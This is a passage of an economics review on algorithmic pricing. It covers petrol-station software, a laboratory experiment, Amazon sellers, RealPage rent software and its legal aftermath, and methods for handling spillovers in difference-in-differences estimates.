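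Suppose two shops sell the same cold remedy. The first sets its price every Monday, and the second uses a program that always charges 10 cents less. If the first shop charges $10, the second charges $9.90. If the first shop cut its price to $9 to win customers, the program would lower the second shop's price to $8.90 within the hour. The first shop would gain no customers and earn a dollar less from each one it kept, so it leaves its price at $10. If both shops had chosen their prices at the same time, without knowing each other's, they might have ended up near $8.

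Both shops charge about $2 more than they would if neither had a program, so the indirect effect on the slow shop's customers is about as large as the effect on the fast shop's. A researcher who compared only the two shops' prices would conclude that the program lowers prices by 10 cents.

Brown and MacKay's model implies that prices rise most where one firm is much faster than the other. Assad and colleagues tested this in the German markets with one adopter and found no rise, so they conclude that the model suits online medicine shops better than petrol stations. German stations without the software may not be slow enough. Stations with no break in their number of price changes still changed prices about four times a day, so a station that cuts its price isn't committed to it for a week.

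Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), as Assad and colleagues recount, searched for algorithms among Amazon's many independent sellers by looking for those whose prices closely followed a target, such as the lowest price on offer for the product. Musolff (2024) also studied algorithmic pricing in online retail, and *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) cites that work as part of the evidence that algorithms can raise prices or help sellers coordinate.

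Ron Berman of the Wharton business school and Hangcheng Zhao of Rutgers found more mixed effects. They repeated nearly 2,400 product searches on Amazon and estimated that about a third of sellers use pricing algorithms, according to Knowledge at Wharton. In categories where many sellers used them, prices were lower if shoppers looked at few products before buying and higher if shoppers compared many.

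Their explanation is advertising. Amazon sellers bid for a place near the top of the search results, often paying too much, and the cost of the bids raises their prices. Algorithms that coordinate can learn to bid less as well as to charge more. The saving on advertising outweighs any weakening of price competition for toothpaste, where a good place matters a lot because people buy after a glance at the first few results, but not for electronics, which people compare carefully. Berman and Zhao calculate that Amazon gains too, because its commission on the extra sales more than makes up for the lost advertising revenue.

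The Amazon evidence comes from comparing product categories, but sellers choose where to use algorithms and may prefer categories where competition is already fierce and prices are already low. Toothpaste and electronics also differ in many ways besides how people shop for them. The data therefore fit the explanation but don't establish that algorithms caused the lower prices. Still, the mechanism shows why researchers should measure more than sellers' margins. Algorithms can reduce one form of competition between sellers and still leave shoppers paying less, because the loss falls partly on the advertising business.

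### People who can choose an algorithm

Researchers can't randomise pricing software across German towns, but they can give or withhold it in a laboratory. Normann and colleagues had 300 participants run invented firms, two to a market. Each firm chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5 in every round. Sixty computerised customers would pay up to 4. They bought from the cheaper firm, and the two firms shared them if their prices were equal. Each game had a 95 percent chance of continuing after each round, and participants played five games.

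A hundred participants set every price themselves. Another hundred could choose, before a game started, to let an algorithm make all their decisions in it. The last hundred could ask for the algorithm's advice and overrule it in any round. Comparing average prices across the three conditions gives the effect of making an algorithm available to a whole market, including firms that turn it down.

The algorithm had learned its strategy beforehand by playing against other algorithms. It charges 4 if both firms charged 4 in the previous round. If the rival charges anything else, the algorithm drops its price to 1, then returns to 4 once both firms have charged 1. Two copies of the algorithm stay at 4 and earn 120 each per round. A rival that undercuts with a price of 3 wins all sixty customers and earns 180, but can earn at most 30 in the next round, when both charge 1. Undercutting therefore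 earns at most 210 over two rounds, compared with 240 for staying at 4.

Participants could choose the algorithm at the start of each game, and between 45 and 86 percent did so, depending on the game and the condition. More chose it when they could overrule it. In the first game, prices were highest among those who could hand over control completely. They then fell, and by the last game prices were significantly higher in the markets with no algorithm than in either type of market with one. Participants who could overrule the algorithm did so repeatedly, and people undercut its prices. Fewer chose it as the games went on.

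The payoffs may explain this. A person who undercuts the algorithm every other round earns 180 and then 30, an average of 105, only 15 less than from cooperating. The firm using the algorithm earns nothing and then 30, an average of 15 instead of 120. A slightly impatient or spiteful rival can therefore make the algorithm a very bad choice for the firm.

In the German two-station markets, margins didn't rise when only one station adopted an algorithm, and in the laboratory prices fell when adoption was partial. Both results suggest that markets with a mix of people and algorithms can behave differently from fully algorithmic ones, and that an estimate from full adoption can't be scaled down in proportion. If half of all stations adopt, the effect depends on whether the adopters are in the same towns.

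People probably interfere with an algorithm's prices less often in practice than in the laboratory, where participants saw every price before it took effect and had little else to do. At a station that changes its price nine times a day, somebody would have to watch the screen to do the same, and one software company says that 80 to 90 percent of station owners leave its default settings alone.

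## Recorded adoption and a model of competition: apartment rents

Owners of large American apartment buildings usually hire a management company, and since the early 2000s many of these companies have used software that recommends a rent for each kind of apartment. The software's sellers used to announce their new customers, so researchers can look up who used it and when, instead of inferring this from price movements as with the German petrol stations. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, use such records to ask whether the software helped landlords set better-informed rents or led them to act as if they had stopped competing.

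Calder-Wang and Kim collected the adoption records by hand from conference surveys of 2008 to 2011, press releases and web searches. They matched these to yearly data on the asking rent and occupancy (the share of apartments with tenants) of 37,216 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. The two dominant products were RealPage's YieldStar and Lease Rent Options (LRO), sold by its competitor Rainmaker. LRO had a similar number of users to YieldStar until RealPage bought it in December 2017. By 2019, 25 percent of the buildings and 34 percent of the apartments used the software, as did all of the 20 largest management companies.

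The count of 2.42 million apartments is close to the 2.55 million that RealPage's disclosures imply. Individual buildings may still be mislabelled, because the data give each building's management company only as of 2019. If Greystar, which adopted in 2010, took over a building in 2015, the building counts as an adopter from 2010. As with the petrol stations, such errors usually shrink the measured difference.

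### Better-informed rents or coordinated rents

The software could help a landlord in two ways. It could follow demand more closely than a person does, so that rents fall sooner in a slump and rise sooner in a recovery. Calder-Wang and Kim call this responsive pricing. Or it could recommend the rents that earn its users the most as a group, which the two call coordinated pricing. This term covers any rents consistent with joint profit maximisation, whether or not there was an agreement.

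The two explanations predict opposite results in a recession. Responsive software cuts rents and fills apartments, while landlords who are slow to notice the slump keep asking the old rent and end up with empty units. Coordinated software would keep adopters' rents at or above everyone else's.

The table gives the differences between adopters and non-adopters in the same metropolitan area and the same quarter of its rent range. The first two columns of results come from the Callaway and Sant'Anna method, one of the newer estimators that Raymond used for staggered adoption.

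| Year | Rent | Occupancy (percentage points) | Rent, with instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | −0.9%* | +0.3* | −2.0%* |
| 2009 | −3.8% | +0.4* | −17.3% |
| 2010 | −0.7%* | −0.2* | −7.3% |
| 2014 | +1.8% | −0.6 | +0.6%* |
| 2015 | +2.7% | −0.7 | +3.6% |
| 2016 | +2.5% | −0.6 | +3.9% |

*Statistically indistinguishable from zero. Rents are in log points.

The 2009 result is good evidence that the software did more than coordinate rents, because coordination alone would not have made adopters' apartments cheaper. The evidence on occupancy is weaker, since the small rise in 2009 could be due to chance.

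In the recovery, adopters charged more and had more empty apartments, which fits both explanations. Suppose an adopter asks $1,600 and a similar building without the software asks $1,560. The same $40 difference would appear if the market now justified $1,600 and only the adopter had noticed, or if the market justified $1,560 and the software had added $40.

Adopters' buildings are also newer and more luxurious, and their managers may have bought the software because of how they expected rents to change. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore use an instrument, the manager's exposure to the software in other cities. They calculate the share of other companies' buildings that use the software in each of those cities, then average the shares, weighted by the number of buildings the manager has in each city. If a manager has 60 buildings in a city where 40 percent of other companies' buildings use the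 software, and 40 buildings in a city where 10 percent do, its exposure is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 10 = 28 percent.

Exposure predicts adoption well, with an F-statistic of 55. The instrumented estimates follow the same pattern over time, but they imply that pricing software cut rents by 17 percent in 2009, which is hard to believe. Companies with high exposure operated in cities such as Seattle and Charlotte, and the recession may have affected them differently from other companies. If so, the estimates would include that difference in the software's effect.

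Comparing adopters with one another comes closer to testing for coordination. If the software coordinates rents, its users should charge more and have more empty apartments where it covers more of the neighbourhood, because tenants have fewer competing buildings to move to. If it only makes pricing more responsive to demand, rents and occupancy should move in the same direction.

Calder-Wang and Kim find the pattern expected from coordination. When the same software covered 10 percentage points more of a neighbourhood's apartments, rents were 0.4 percent higher and occupancy 0.4 points lower for YieldStar users, and 0.7 percent higher and 0.6 points lower for LRO users. The share of apartments using the other product made no clear difference to rents. But rising costs would also raise rents and lower occupancy, for instance if repair costs rose fastest in the neighbourhoods where the software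 was spreading.

Other comparisons of users and non-users have the same problem. *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026) describes a UC Berkeley investigation that matched buildings on their characteristics and found that RealPage users charged higher rents. Higher rents alone can't show whether the software was pricing with better information or coordinating prices among landlords.

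### Own profit and joint profit in two buildings

Economists use a conduct test to check which kind of behaviour the observed prices fit. An invented example shows how landlords' behaviour changes the rent. Buildings A and B are identical, and each occupied apartment costs its landlord $1,000 a month. When both charge $1,500, each has 100 tenants. If only one building raises its rent, it loses one tenant for every $5 it adds. One in five of those tenants moves to the other building, and the rest find homes elsewhere.

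At a rent of $1,500, each building earns 100 × $500 = $50,000. If A alone raises its rent to $1,550, it loses 10 tenants and earns 90 × $550 = $49,500, so A is better off staying at $1,500. But two of the 10 tenants move to B, whose profit rises by 2 × $500 = $1,000. Someone who owned both buildings would gain $500 from the increase.

The two buildings together earn the most when each charges $1,562.50. Each then has 90 tenants and earns 90 × $562.50 = $50,625. A's landlord would not choose this rent independently, because A would earn more by undercutting B. Software that advises both landlords on rents could recommend it if the software took B's profit into account when setting A's rent.

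A landlord maximising its own profit sets a markup (rent minus cost) equal to its number of tenants divided by the number it loses per dollar of rent increase. For A that is 100 / 0.2 = $500. If the landlords maximise joint profit, tenants who move between A and B don't count as lost. When both raise their rents, each building loses only 0.16 tenants per dollar. Each has 90 tenants at the higher rent, so the markup is 90 / 0.16 = $562.50.

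### Inferring the cost

Researchers usually see only the rent and the number of tenants, here $1,562.50 and 90, and not what an apartment costs to let. If they knew the cost was $1,000 a month, they could subtract it from the rent to get the markup. Without the cost, the data fit two explanations. If the landlords maximise their own profit, the markup is 90 / 0.2 = $450 and the cost is $1,112.50. If they maximise joint profit, the markup is $562.50 and the cost is $1,000.

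A different town can help separate them. Buildings C and D there are so different that no tenant who leaves one considers the other. Each still charges $1,500, has 100 tenants and loses one tenant for every extra $5. Since C and D don't compete, maximizing own profit and maximizing joint profit lead to the same rent, and the cost is $1,000 under either assumption.

If A and B maximise joint profit, their cost is also $1,000. If they maximise own profit, their cost must be $112.50 higher than that of C and D. Having a similar building nearby should not make an apartment more expensive to let, so joint profit is the better explanation. If A and B had charged $1,500 and had 100 tenants each, own profit would have been the better explanation by the same reasoning.

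Calder-Wang and Kim apply this idea to about 11,600 buildings in ten metropolitan areas. They first estimate how renters choose homes, using each building's rent and occupancy together with survey data on renters' incomes, ages and families. On average, a building that raises its rent by 1 percent loses 3.26 percent of its tenants. About 79 percent of those tenants move to homes outside the data, such as houses and small buildings, and 21 percent move to another building in the data.

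For each kind of behaviour, they then calculate the markups and subtract them from the rents to get the implied costs. They check whether unexplained changes in these costs are related to the number of nearby competing buildings that are similar in age, number of bedrooms and quality. If the assumed behaviour is the right one, the two should be unrelated. The test could go wrong if similar new buildings tended to open just as local costs rose, for example because the same boom attracted developers and raised the wages of maintenance staff.

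### Same software and different software

The test statistic compares how badly the two explanations fail this check. At the usual 5 percent level, a value above 1.96 favours joint profit, a value below −1.96 favours own profit, and a value in between does not distinguish between them. The table gives the results with full joint profit maximisation as the alternative to competition.

| Landlords who might coordinate | Years | Test statistic |
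|---|---|---|
| YieldStar users with one another | 2009–2017 | 2.82 |
| LRO users with one another | 2009–2017 | 2.21 |
| All users of the merged company | 2018–2019 | 1.48 |
| YieldStar users with LRO users | 2009–2017 | 0.46 |

The test favours a model in which users of the same software maximise joint profit, but not one in which users of different software do. The evidence for each product is not overwhelming. Treating buildings with the same management company as one firm, in case the ownership records miss some connections, reduces the test statistics to 2.21 for YieldStar and 2.14 for LRO. The paper's text gives slightly higher statistics than its table, 2.93 and 2.67, but both versions pass the threshold.

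The result for different software does not establish whether YieldStar users competed with LRO users. When the alternative was slight coordination, with each landlord giving a rival's profit a tenth of the weight of its own, the statistic was 1.92, just short of the threshold.

RealPage's purchase of LRO could have been a cleaner experiment. Rents should have risen most where the two products had split the market evenly, because joining them would have created the largest new group there. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant change in rents or occupancy the following year. However, RealPage says the products kept separate databases, so the purchase may not have changed how landlords set rents.

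Ezrielev (2025), in *Is There an Economic Justification for the Attacks on Rent Algorithms?*, points out that the Justice Department accused YieldStar and its successor, but not LRO, of pooling landlords' private data. If LRO users' rents also look coordinated, shared private data can't be the whole explanation. Calder-Wang and Kim list other possible explanations. A program may set rents too high because it ignores rivals' reactions or underestimates how many tenants a rent increase drives away. The test could also be picking up something that large professional landlords have in common.

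Because house investors each build their own model, their closest parallel is the relationship between YieldStar users and LRO users, and there is no clear evidence that these two groups coordinate. House investors are also buyers, so if they maximised joint profit, they would bid less for houses and prices would fall. Raymond finds that prices rose after they arrived, which fits separate models competing for the same houses better than coordination.

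### The $25 markup and non-adopters' rents

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint profit maximisation added an average of $24.90 a month to the markup on an adopter's apartment in 2019, about 1.4 percent of the average rent of $1,798. In 2009, when fewer buildings used the software, it added $13.60. If all the merged company's customers had coordinated fully, the 2019 figure would have been $53.10. The slides for their February 2026 talk present this higher figure as the main result, though the test for the merged company did not clearly support full coordination.

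Landlords use the software for about 4.2 million American apartments. At $24.90 a month each, the total is $105 million a month, or about $1.26 billion a year, although the paper reports $1.5 billion. The calculation applies an estimate from ten metropolitan areas to the whole country, including places where few landlords use the software and coordination could add little to rents.

The $24.90 is the difference between two markups at the observed rents and occupancies, and the rise in rents may be smaller. In the two-building example, the same calculation gives $562.50 − $450 = $112.50, but coordination raised the rent by only $62.50. The two figures differ because competing landlords would cut their rents and gain tenants, and a fuller building has a higher markup even under competition. This gap is probably much smaller in Calder-Wang and Kim's demand model, because each building has a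 tiny share of the market. But their model also allows costs to fall as a building empties, which could make the rise in rents smaller than the difference in markups.

The test assumes that the software does not coordinate adopters with non-adopters, which is reasonable because non-adopters get no recommendations. It takes non-adopters' rents as given and measures how adopters responded to them, so it does not need to assume that non-adopters set their rents well. This makes the test more robust, but it means the $24.90 leaves out any second-order effect on non-adopters' tenants.

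If adopters raise their rents, some of their tenants look elsewhere, and non-adopters can charge more. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore consider their estimate a lower bound. It is plausibly a lower bound on the total cost to renters, but not necessarily on the rise in adopters' own rents. They don't calculate the rents that everyone would charge without coordination, because they have no model of how non-adopters would behave.

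They estimate that non-adopters' markups were 1.49 times the most profitable level in 2009–2011 and 0.71 times that level in 2016–2019, which fits landlords who are slow to react. But the errors are surprisingly large. With markups of about 30 percent of the rent, they imply that non-adopters' rents were around 15 percent too high in the earlier years and 9 percent too low in the later ones. In the direct comparison, adopters charged only 4 percent less than non-adopters in 2009 and 2.5 percent more in 2016. The estimated errors may therefore include differences in cost that the model doesn't capture.

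### The White House estimate

The White House Council of Economic Advisers published a much larger estimate in December 2024. *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* puts the cost of coordination at $70 a month for each apartment using RealPage's products, or 4 percent of the rent, and $3.8 billion in total for 2023. The estimate also leaves out any rise in non-adopters' rents. The paper assumes, based on Calder-Wang and Kim's earlier results, that landlords coordinated, and does not test whether they did.

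The method in the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) uses two elasticities from Calder-Wang and Kim's 2024 draft. An elasticity is the percentage change in the number of tenants when the rent rises by 1 percent. In the draft, it is −4.79 for a single building and −1.93 for all apartments together. The elasticity for a group of software users lies between these two, depending on the group's share of the city's apartments.

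If a quarter of apartments use the same software, the group's elasticity is −4.79 + 0.25 × (4.79 − 1.93) = −4.075. The most profitable markup is the rent divided by the size of the elasticity, so a rent of $1,800 includes a markup of about $442 over a cost of about $1,358. A landlord acting alone, with the same cost and an elasticity of −4.79, would charge about $1,717. Coordination therefore raises the rent by about $83 a month.

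The $83 estimate depends heavily on the −1.93. In the 2026 paper, 79 percent of the tenants who leave a building go to homes outside the data. If every building in the data raised its rent, each should therefore lose about 79 percent as many tenants as it would by raising its rent alone. The figure for a single building is −4.79, so the group figure would be about −3.8, and the $83 would fall to $26.

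This rough calculation mixes two versions of the paper, but it suggests that the second elasticity explains much of the gap between $70 and $25. The 2026 figures are also inconsistent with each other, since multiplying the single-building elasticity of 3.26 by 0.79 gives about 2.6, while the paper gives 1.30 for all buildings together, perhaps because it defines that elasticity differently.

### The replies

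RealPage told Axios (*Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says*, 2024) that the White House estimate falsely assumes RealPage's customers coordinate rents. That is a fair objection to the White House calculation, but it doesn't apply to Calder-Wang and Kim's test, which compares coordination with competition instead of assuming coordination.

Ezrielev criticises that study too, mainly for assuming that a company that adopts the software keeps using it in all its buildings. He also cites the Justice Department's complaint, which reports that users reject more than half of the recommendations, whereas Calder-Wang and Kim cite press reports that managers accept 80 to 90 percent. A landlord can reject a recommendation and still charge more than it would under competition, so rejections alone don't show that rents are competitive.

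Four other critics accept an effect of about 1.5 percent and argue that we should expect it to be small. In *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, Doane, Froeb and colleagues note that landlords gain from coordination only if tenants who leave one building would move to another. If B in the example is full, the two tenants who leave A can't move there, and B's $1,000 gain disappears. American apartments were 94.3 percent occupied in February 2026, so the critics expect the gain from coordination to be tiny.

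They also argue that sharing data can lower rents. A landlord who knows that a rival has many empty apartments may cut the rent to keep tenants, and the rival may then cut its rents too. Better forecasts could also lower rents, because a landlord who is more certain about next month's demand has less reason to hold an apartment empty in the hope of a better offer. *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*, the technical paper behind the article, derives these results by simulating a market in which tenants arrive and leave at random.

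The simulations show that the mechanism is possible, but they don't measure how strong it is in any city. Adopters in Calder-Wang and Kim's data had more vacancies on average, with occupancy of 91.6 percent, compared with 93.6 percent for non-adopters. Froeb and Tschantz, two of the four authors, disclose that they have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

Shared data affects how to interpret the conduct test, which assumes that each landlord knows enough to choose the most profitable rent. Rents could change when landlords learn more, even if they compete as hard as before. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) propose a way to separate the effects of shared information from collusion in the same rental data. They work out which costs could explain the observed rents if landlords competed, whatever information they shared.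 If no plausible cost fits, better information can't explain the rents.

### Bans as experiments in reverse

If the software raised rents, banning it should lower them, so each ban could serve as a natural experiment. According to Rojo's *How Cities Are Regulating AI-Driven Rent Pricing* (2026), San Francisco was the first city to pass a ban, in August 2024, and it took effect that October. Philadelphia and Minneapolis also passed bans, with Minneapolis's starting in 2026. New York's ban took effect on 15 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law* (2025), and a California law followed on 1 January 2026.

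No study seems to have estimated the effect of any of these laws. The figures people cite are simple changes over time. The Washington Examiner's *The tech ban driving up housing prices* (2026) notes that asking rents rose by 16.9 percent in a year in San Francisco and 7.3 percent in New York, and that both cities ban the software. But San Francisco's ban was already several months old when that year began, and the city's AI companies were growing fast. Rent growth also differed by almost 10 percentage points between the two cities, so forces other than the bans clearly matter a great deal.

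The likely effect of a ban is much smaller than those differences. If the software adds 1.4 percent to adopters' rents and a third of apartments use it, a ban that removed the whole increase would lower the average rent by about 0.5 percent. With only a few cities with bans, a researcher could not tell such a change from ordinary variation in rents.

Most of the bans also leave the software in place. Ezrielev notes that they focus on rivals' private data, so landlords can keep using algorithms that rely on public data or their own records. GlobeSt's *Decoding San Diego's New Apartment Rent Algorithm Ordinance* (2025) reports that San Diego's ordinance explicitly allows public data, and quotes a commentator who says that California's law covers public data too. New York's law targets companies that knowingly or recklessly run a platform for collusive rent-setting, according to The Habitat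 Group. A study of these laws would mostly measure the effect of losing rivals' data, which might be close to zero even if the algorithms themselves have a large effect.

Landlords may also have changed their behaviour before the laws took effect. Tenants began suing RealPage and its customers in October 2022, and the Justice Department sued the company in August 2024 and added six large landlords in January 2025. A landlord worried about a lawsuit might have dropped the software long before any ban, so the baseline for the comparison would already include part of the effect. Some laws were also delayed. Shelterforce's *Legislators Push Back Against Rent Setting Software* (2025) reported that Berkeley paused its ban until March 2026 after RealPage sued.

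The hardest problem is that RealPage's software changed in the comparison cities too. On 24 November 2025 the company agreed to a nationwide settlement with the Justice Department. Its main terms, according to Calder-Wang and Kim's slides, require RealPage to stop using competitors' private data when it recommends rents and to remove features that limit rent cuts. Doane and colleagues add that any such data must be at least 12 months old and that the software can't model areas smaller than a state. RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing.

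Suppose the settlement lowers adopters' rents by $20 everywhere, and New York's ban lowers them by another $5. Comparing New York with Chicago would show a fall of only $5, although adopters' rents in New York fell by $25 in total. San Francisco's ban came about a year before the settlement, a short time when most leases last 12 months or more.

Researchers could instead study the settlement by comparing cities where the software was more or less common beforehand. In 2019, 44 percent of the buildings in the Raleigh-Durham data used it, compared with 3 percent in Milwaukee. If private data helped landlords coordinate, rents should fall most in places like Raleigh-Durham. If Doane and colleagues are right, rents there should rise and occupancy should fall. The parallel trends assumption would be doubtful, since cities where the software is common also tend to have newer buildings and different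 rates of construction.

Comparing buildings with and without the software within each city would remove those citywide differences, but it would also remove any change in non-adopters' rents. The comparison would need up-to-date records of who uses the software. Calder-Wang and Kim's records come largely from companies willing to announce their use of it, and few landlords are likely to do so after the lawsuits.

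The effect of a ban also depends on the state of the rental market. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that in Seattle, responsive pricing lowered adopters' rents in 2009 by more than coordination raised them, while in 2019 both raised rents. A ban on the software might therefore lower rents in a boom and raise them in a recession, even if coordination raises rents in both.

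## Spillovers between markets and the national effect

Comparing whole markets, such as counties or cities, accounts for the effects buyers have on one another within each market. But investors can move money between counties, and a family that is outbid on a house in one county can look in another, so the no-spillover assumption can fail for counties too.

### Two counties that share investors

Elm and Fir are invented counties where equal numbers of houses sell. Elm puts its property records online while Fir keeps its records on paper, and some investors switch from buying in Fir to buying in Elm. Prices are 4 percent higher in Elm and 1 percent lower in Fir than if neither county had gone online. A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts Fir's change from Elm's and gives 4 − (−1) = 5 percent. The true effect in Elm is 4 percent, and the average effect over the two counties is (4 −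 1) / 2 = 1.5 percent.

Fir's prices could instead rise by 1 percent if the investors bring new money to Elm and the families they outbid buy in Fir, just as some of Alder's buyers went to Birch in the first section.

| | Investors leave Fir | Outbid families move to Fir |
|---|---|---|
| True effect in Elm | +4% | +4% |
| True effect in Fir | −1% | +1% |
| Difference-in-differences estimate | +5% | +3% |
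| Average effect over both counties | +1.5% | +2.5% |

Butts proves the general rule behind the table. Difference-in-differences gives the effect on the treated places minus the average spillover onto the comparison places.

With many comparison counties, the estimate for Elm can be nearly right but far from the national effect. Suppose the investors' money comes in equal parts from 19 other counties, and prices in each fall by 4/19 of a percent, or about 0.2 percent. The estimate for Elm is then 4.2 percent, close to the true 4. But the 19 small falls together offset Elm's rise, so the average price over all twenty counties does not change.

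The average effect also doesn't show what would happen if every county put its records online. Once Fir's records are as readable as Elm's, some of the investors may return to Fir, and Elm's 4 percent may shrink.

### Whether data travel and whether money does

Raymond tests one way counties could affect one another. If a model trained on one county's records could also value houses in another, algorithmic investors could have entered counties whose records were still on paper. For each of the 400 counties, she trained a price model on sales from before the county's records went online. She then tested it on houses in the same county and in a different county drawn at random, repeating this 100 times per county. The average error was about $20,000 in the same county, or 10 percent of the sale price, and nearly $80,000 in the other county, or 39 percent.

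An error of 39 percent would ruin an investor, but the test is easy to pass because it pairs counties at random. A firm predicting prices in a county without online records would use data from a similar county nearby, or pool data from several. A model trained in one Atlanta suburb would presumably do better in the next suburb than in the Appalachians.

The test also can't detect investors moving their money between markets. A firm may spend less in Fir because it has started to buy in Elm, even if it never uses Elm's data to value a house in Fir. Raymond's algorithmic investors bought mostly outside their home state, so they could easily move their spending.

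How much this matters depends on which counties the firms moved money out of. Algorithmic investors bought almost nothing in counties with paper records, so they had little to withdraw from them. The newer staggered-rollout estimators use only those counties for comparison, so this problem probably doesn't bias the estimated rise in algorithmic buying. The estimated 3 percent rise in average prices is more likely to be biased, because it comes from ordinary least squares, which also uses counties that went online earlier, where these firms were already buying. The 3 percent is too high if firms moved part of their budgets from those counties to newly digitised ones, and too low if outbid households moved to counties still on paper.

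The national effect depends on whether the money was new to housing. If an investment firm raised extra capital because its models worked well, its purchases added to total demand for houses. If it had a fixed budget and bought in North Carolina instead of Arizona, prices rose in one state and fell in the other. Raymond's data cover only four states, so they would look the same in both cases.

### Larger markets and rings of distance

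The simplest remedy is to define the markets more broadly. Suppose a researcher combines Elm and Fir into one region and compares it with Hazel, a distant county where nothing changed. In the case where investors leave Fir, the estimate is 1.5 percent, which is the correct average. This method assumes that neither money nor buyers cross the region's boundary. It also leaves fewer units to compare and hides Elm's gain and Fir's loss, which a policymaker may want to see separately.

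Butts keeps the counties separate and sorts the untreated ones into rings by distance from the nearest treated county. The method estimates a separate effect for each ring, using the counties beyond the last ring to measure the ordinary trend. With Fir in a ring and Hazel beyond it, the estimates are 4 percent for Elm and −1 percent for Fir. The researcher needs to know only a distance beyond which the spillover is zero, not how it fades before that point.

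Some of the bias remains if the researcher sets that distance too short, but a longer distance leaves fewer comparison counties, and a county 300 miles away is less likely to have followed Elm's trend. In a staggered rollout, researchers can estimate the ordinary trend only from counties that are not online and not near an online county. Counties in Raymond's four states went online in waves, so within a few years hardly any would qualify.

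Butts applies the rings to an earlier study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal programme that began building dams in 1934 and made electricity much cheaper for factories. In an ordinary comparison for 1940 to 2000, manufacturing employment grew 5.6 percent per decade faster in the programme's area than elsewhere. With four 50-mile rings around the area, the estimate falls to 3.5 percent and is no longer distinguishable from zero, because manufacturing had shrunk in the surrounding counties. The estimated loss of farm jobs grows from 5.1 to 7.4 percent per decade, because the surrounding counties had lost farm workers too.

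The manufacturing results also raise a doubt about the method's main assumption. The estimated loss was 2.0 percent per decade within 50 miles of the programme's border and 3.0 percent between 150 and 200 miles away, so it did not fade with distance. Butts suggests that the closest counties benefited from the new industry nearby, which offset part of their loss. That may be right, but a spillover still this large at 200 miles could well extend farther. The more distant counties may also have been on a different trend.

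The choice between near and far comparison areas can determine whether a study finds an effect. Empowerment Zones were poor American neighbourhoods where the federal government gave businesses tax breaks. According to Butts, one study compared them with neighbourhoods whose applications had failed, most of them far away, and found large falls in poverty. Another compared them with areas within 1,000 feet of a zone and found no significant effect. Benefits that spread to the streets just outside the zones could explain both results.

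### Exposure without distance

Distance is a poor guide to spillovers between house markets when a firm in New York is choosing between Charlotte and Nashville. Berg, Reisinger and Streitz (2020), in *Spillover Effects in Empirical Corporate Finance*, use a different measure of exposure, the share of firms in an industry or region that receive the treatment. Their equation is

y = β₀ + β₁ · d + β(T) · s · d + β(C) · s · (1 − d) + ε.

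Here y is a firm's outcome, d is 1 if the firm is treated and 0 if not, and s is the share of treated firms in its group. β₁ is the effect of treatment on a firm when almost no other firm in its group is treated. β(T) and β(C) are the spillovers onto treated and untreated firms as s rises from 0 to 1.

They use coffee shops to illustrate the problem. The price of beans rises for some shops, and each shop's sales are 10 − 4d + 3.6s, where d is 1 if the shop pays the higher price and 0 if it doesn't, and s is the share of shops in its city that pay it. Paying more for beans lowers a shop's sales by 4 units, but every shop sells more when its rivals' costs rise. In half the cities 90 percent of shops pay the higher price, and in the other half 10 percent do, so most affected shops are in cities where most of their rivals are affected too. Affected shops' sales average 8.95, and unaffected shops'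 sales average 10.65.

The difference is −1.7, which matches neither the effect on a single shop, −4, nor what the effect would be if every shop paid more, −4 + 3.6 = −0.4. Random assignment does not prevent this error, since chance decided which shops were affected. *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects* relates gaps like this to the economics of demand. Customers can switch shops when only some raise their prices, but when all of them do, customers can only drink less coffee.

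Berg and colleagues then re-examine a lending cut by Commerzbank, a large German bank. It had lost money on American mortgage investments and on the failures of Lehman Brothers and Icelandic banks, and these losses were unrelated to its German borrowers. In data on 23,436 firms, employment growth from 2008 to 2012 was 5.5 percentage points lower at firms that relied entirely on Commerzbank. An estimate that ignored spillovers was less than half as large, because other firms in the same counties had also shrunk. In the average county, about three jobs were lost through spillovers for every job lost directly.

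Berg and colleagues attribute the spillover to lower local spending, and firms that sell mainly to local customers suffered more from it. But their equation assumes no spillovers between counties. People who lost their jobs presumably also bought fewer cars and washing machines made elsewhere in Germany, and the count of three jobs leaves out the resulting job losses.

For house investors, exposure could be measured as the share of an investor's other counties that have gone online, averaged over the investors active in a county. A researcher could calculate this from public deeds, which name the buyers. The estimate would still depend on correct records of who uses an algorithm, because errors in those records can look like spillovers.

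Suppose pricing software raises a petrol station's margin by 1 cent and has no effect on its rivals. In one town, 50 of 100 stations use it, and a researcher identifies 40 of them. The researcher counts the other 60 as non-adopters, but 10 of them use the software, which raises the group's average margin by 10/60 = 0.17 cents. In a second town, 10 of 100 stations use it and the researcher identifies 8. The 92 counted as non-adopters include 2 that use the software, which raises their average margin by only 0.02 cents. The researcher would therefore find that non-adopters earn more where more of their rivals have adopted, although there is no spillover.

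Many researchers ignore spillovers. Berg and colleagues found 103 difference-in-differences papers in the main economics and finance journals of 2017, and only 17 measured spillovers.

### Spillovers that run through prices

Another remedy is to model how treating one participant affects others through prices. Munro and colleagues, whose trial design appeared in the first section, assume that these effects occur only through the observed prices of a limited number of goods. They calculate the change in price by dividing the extra demand that the treatment creates by the rate at which a higher price reduces excess demand. They then multiply the change in price by people's response to it to get the indirect effect.

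For example, suppose that giving valuation software to one more buyer in every hundred raises demand for houses by 0.2 percent at current prices. Suppose also that each 1 percent rise in price reduces demand relative to supply by 0.5 percent, because some buyers give up and some owners decide to sell. Prices then rise by 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 percent. Multiplying by 100 would imply a rise of 40 percent if every buyer had the software, but nobody has observed how people behave at such prices. For this reason, Munro and colleagues argue that data from one connected market can't be used to estimate the all-against-none effect without further assumptions.

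A researcher could treat Elm's and Fir's houses as two goods in such a model and estimate how demand in Fir responds to prices in Elm. Without random changes in fees, the researcher would need an instrument that shifts prices in only one county. The model would also leave out effects that don't spread through prices, such as Fir's landlords hearing about a new valuation method from a colleague in Elm.

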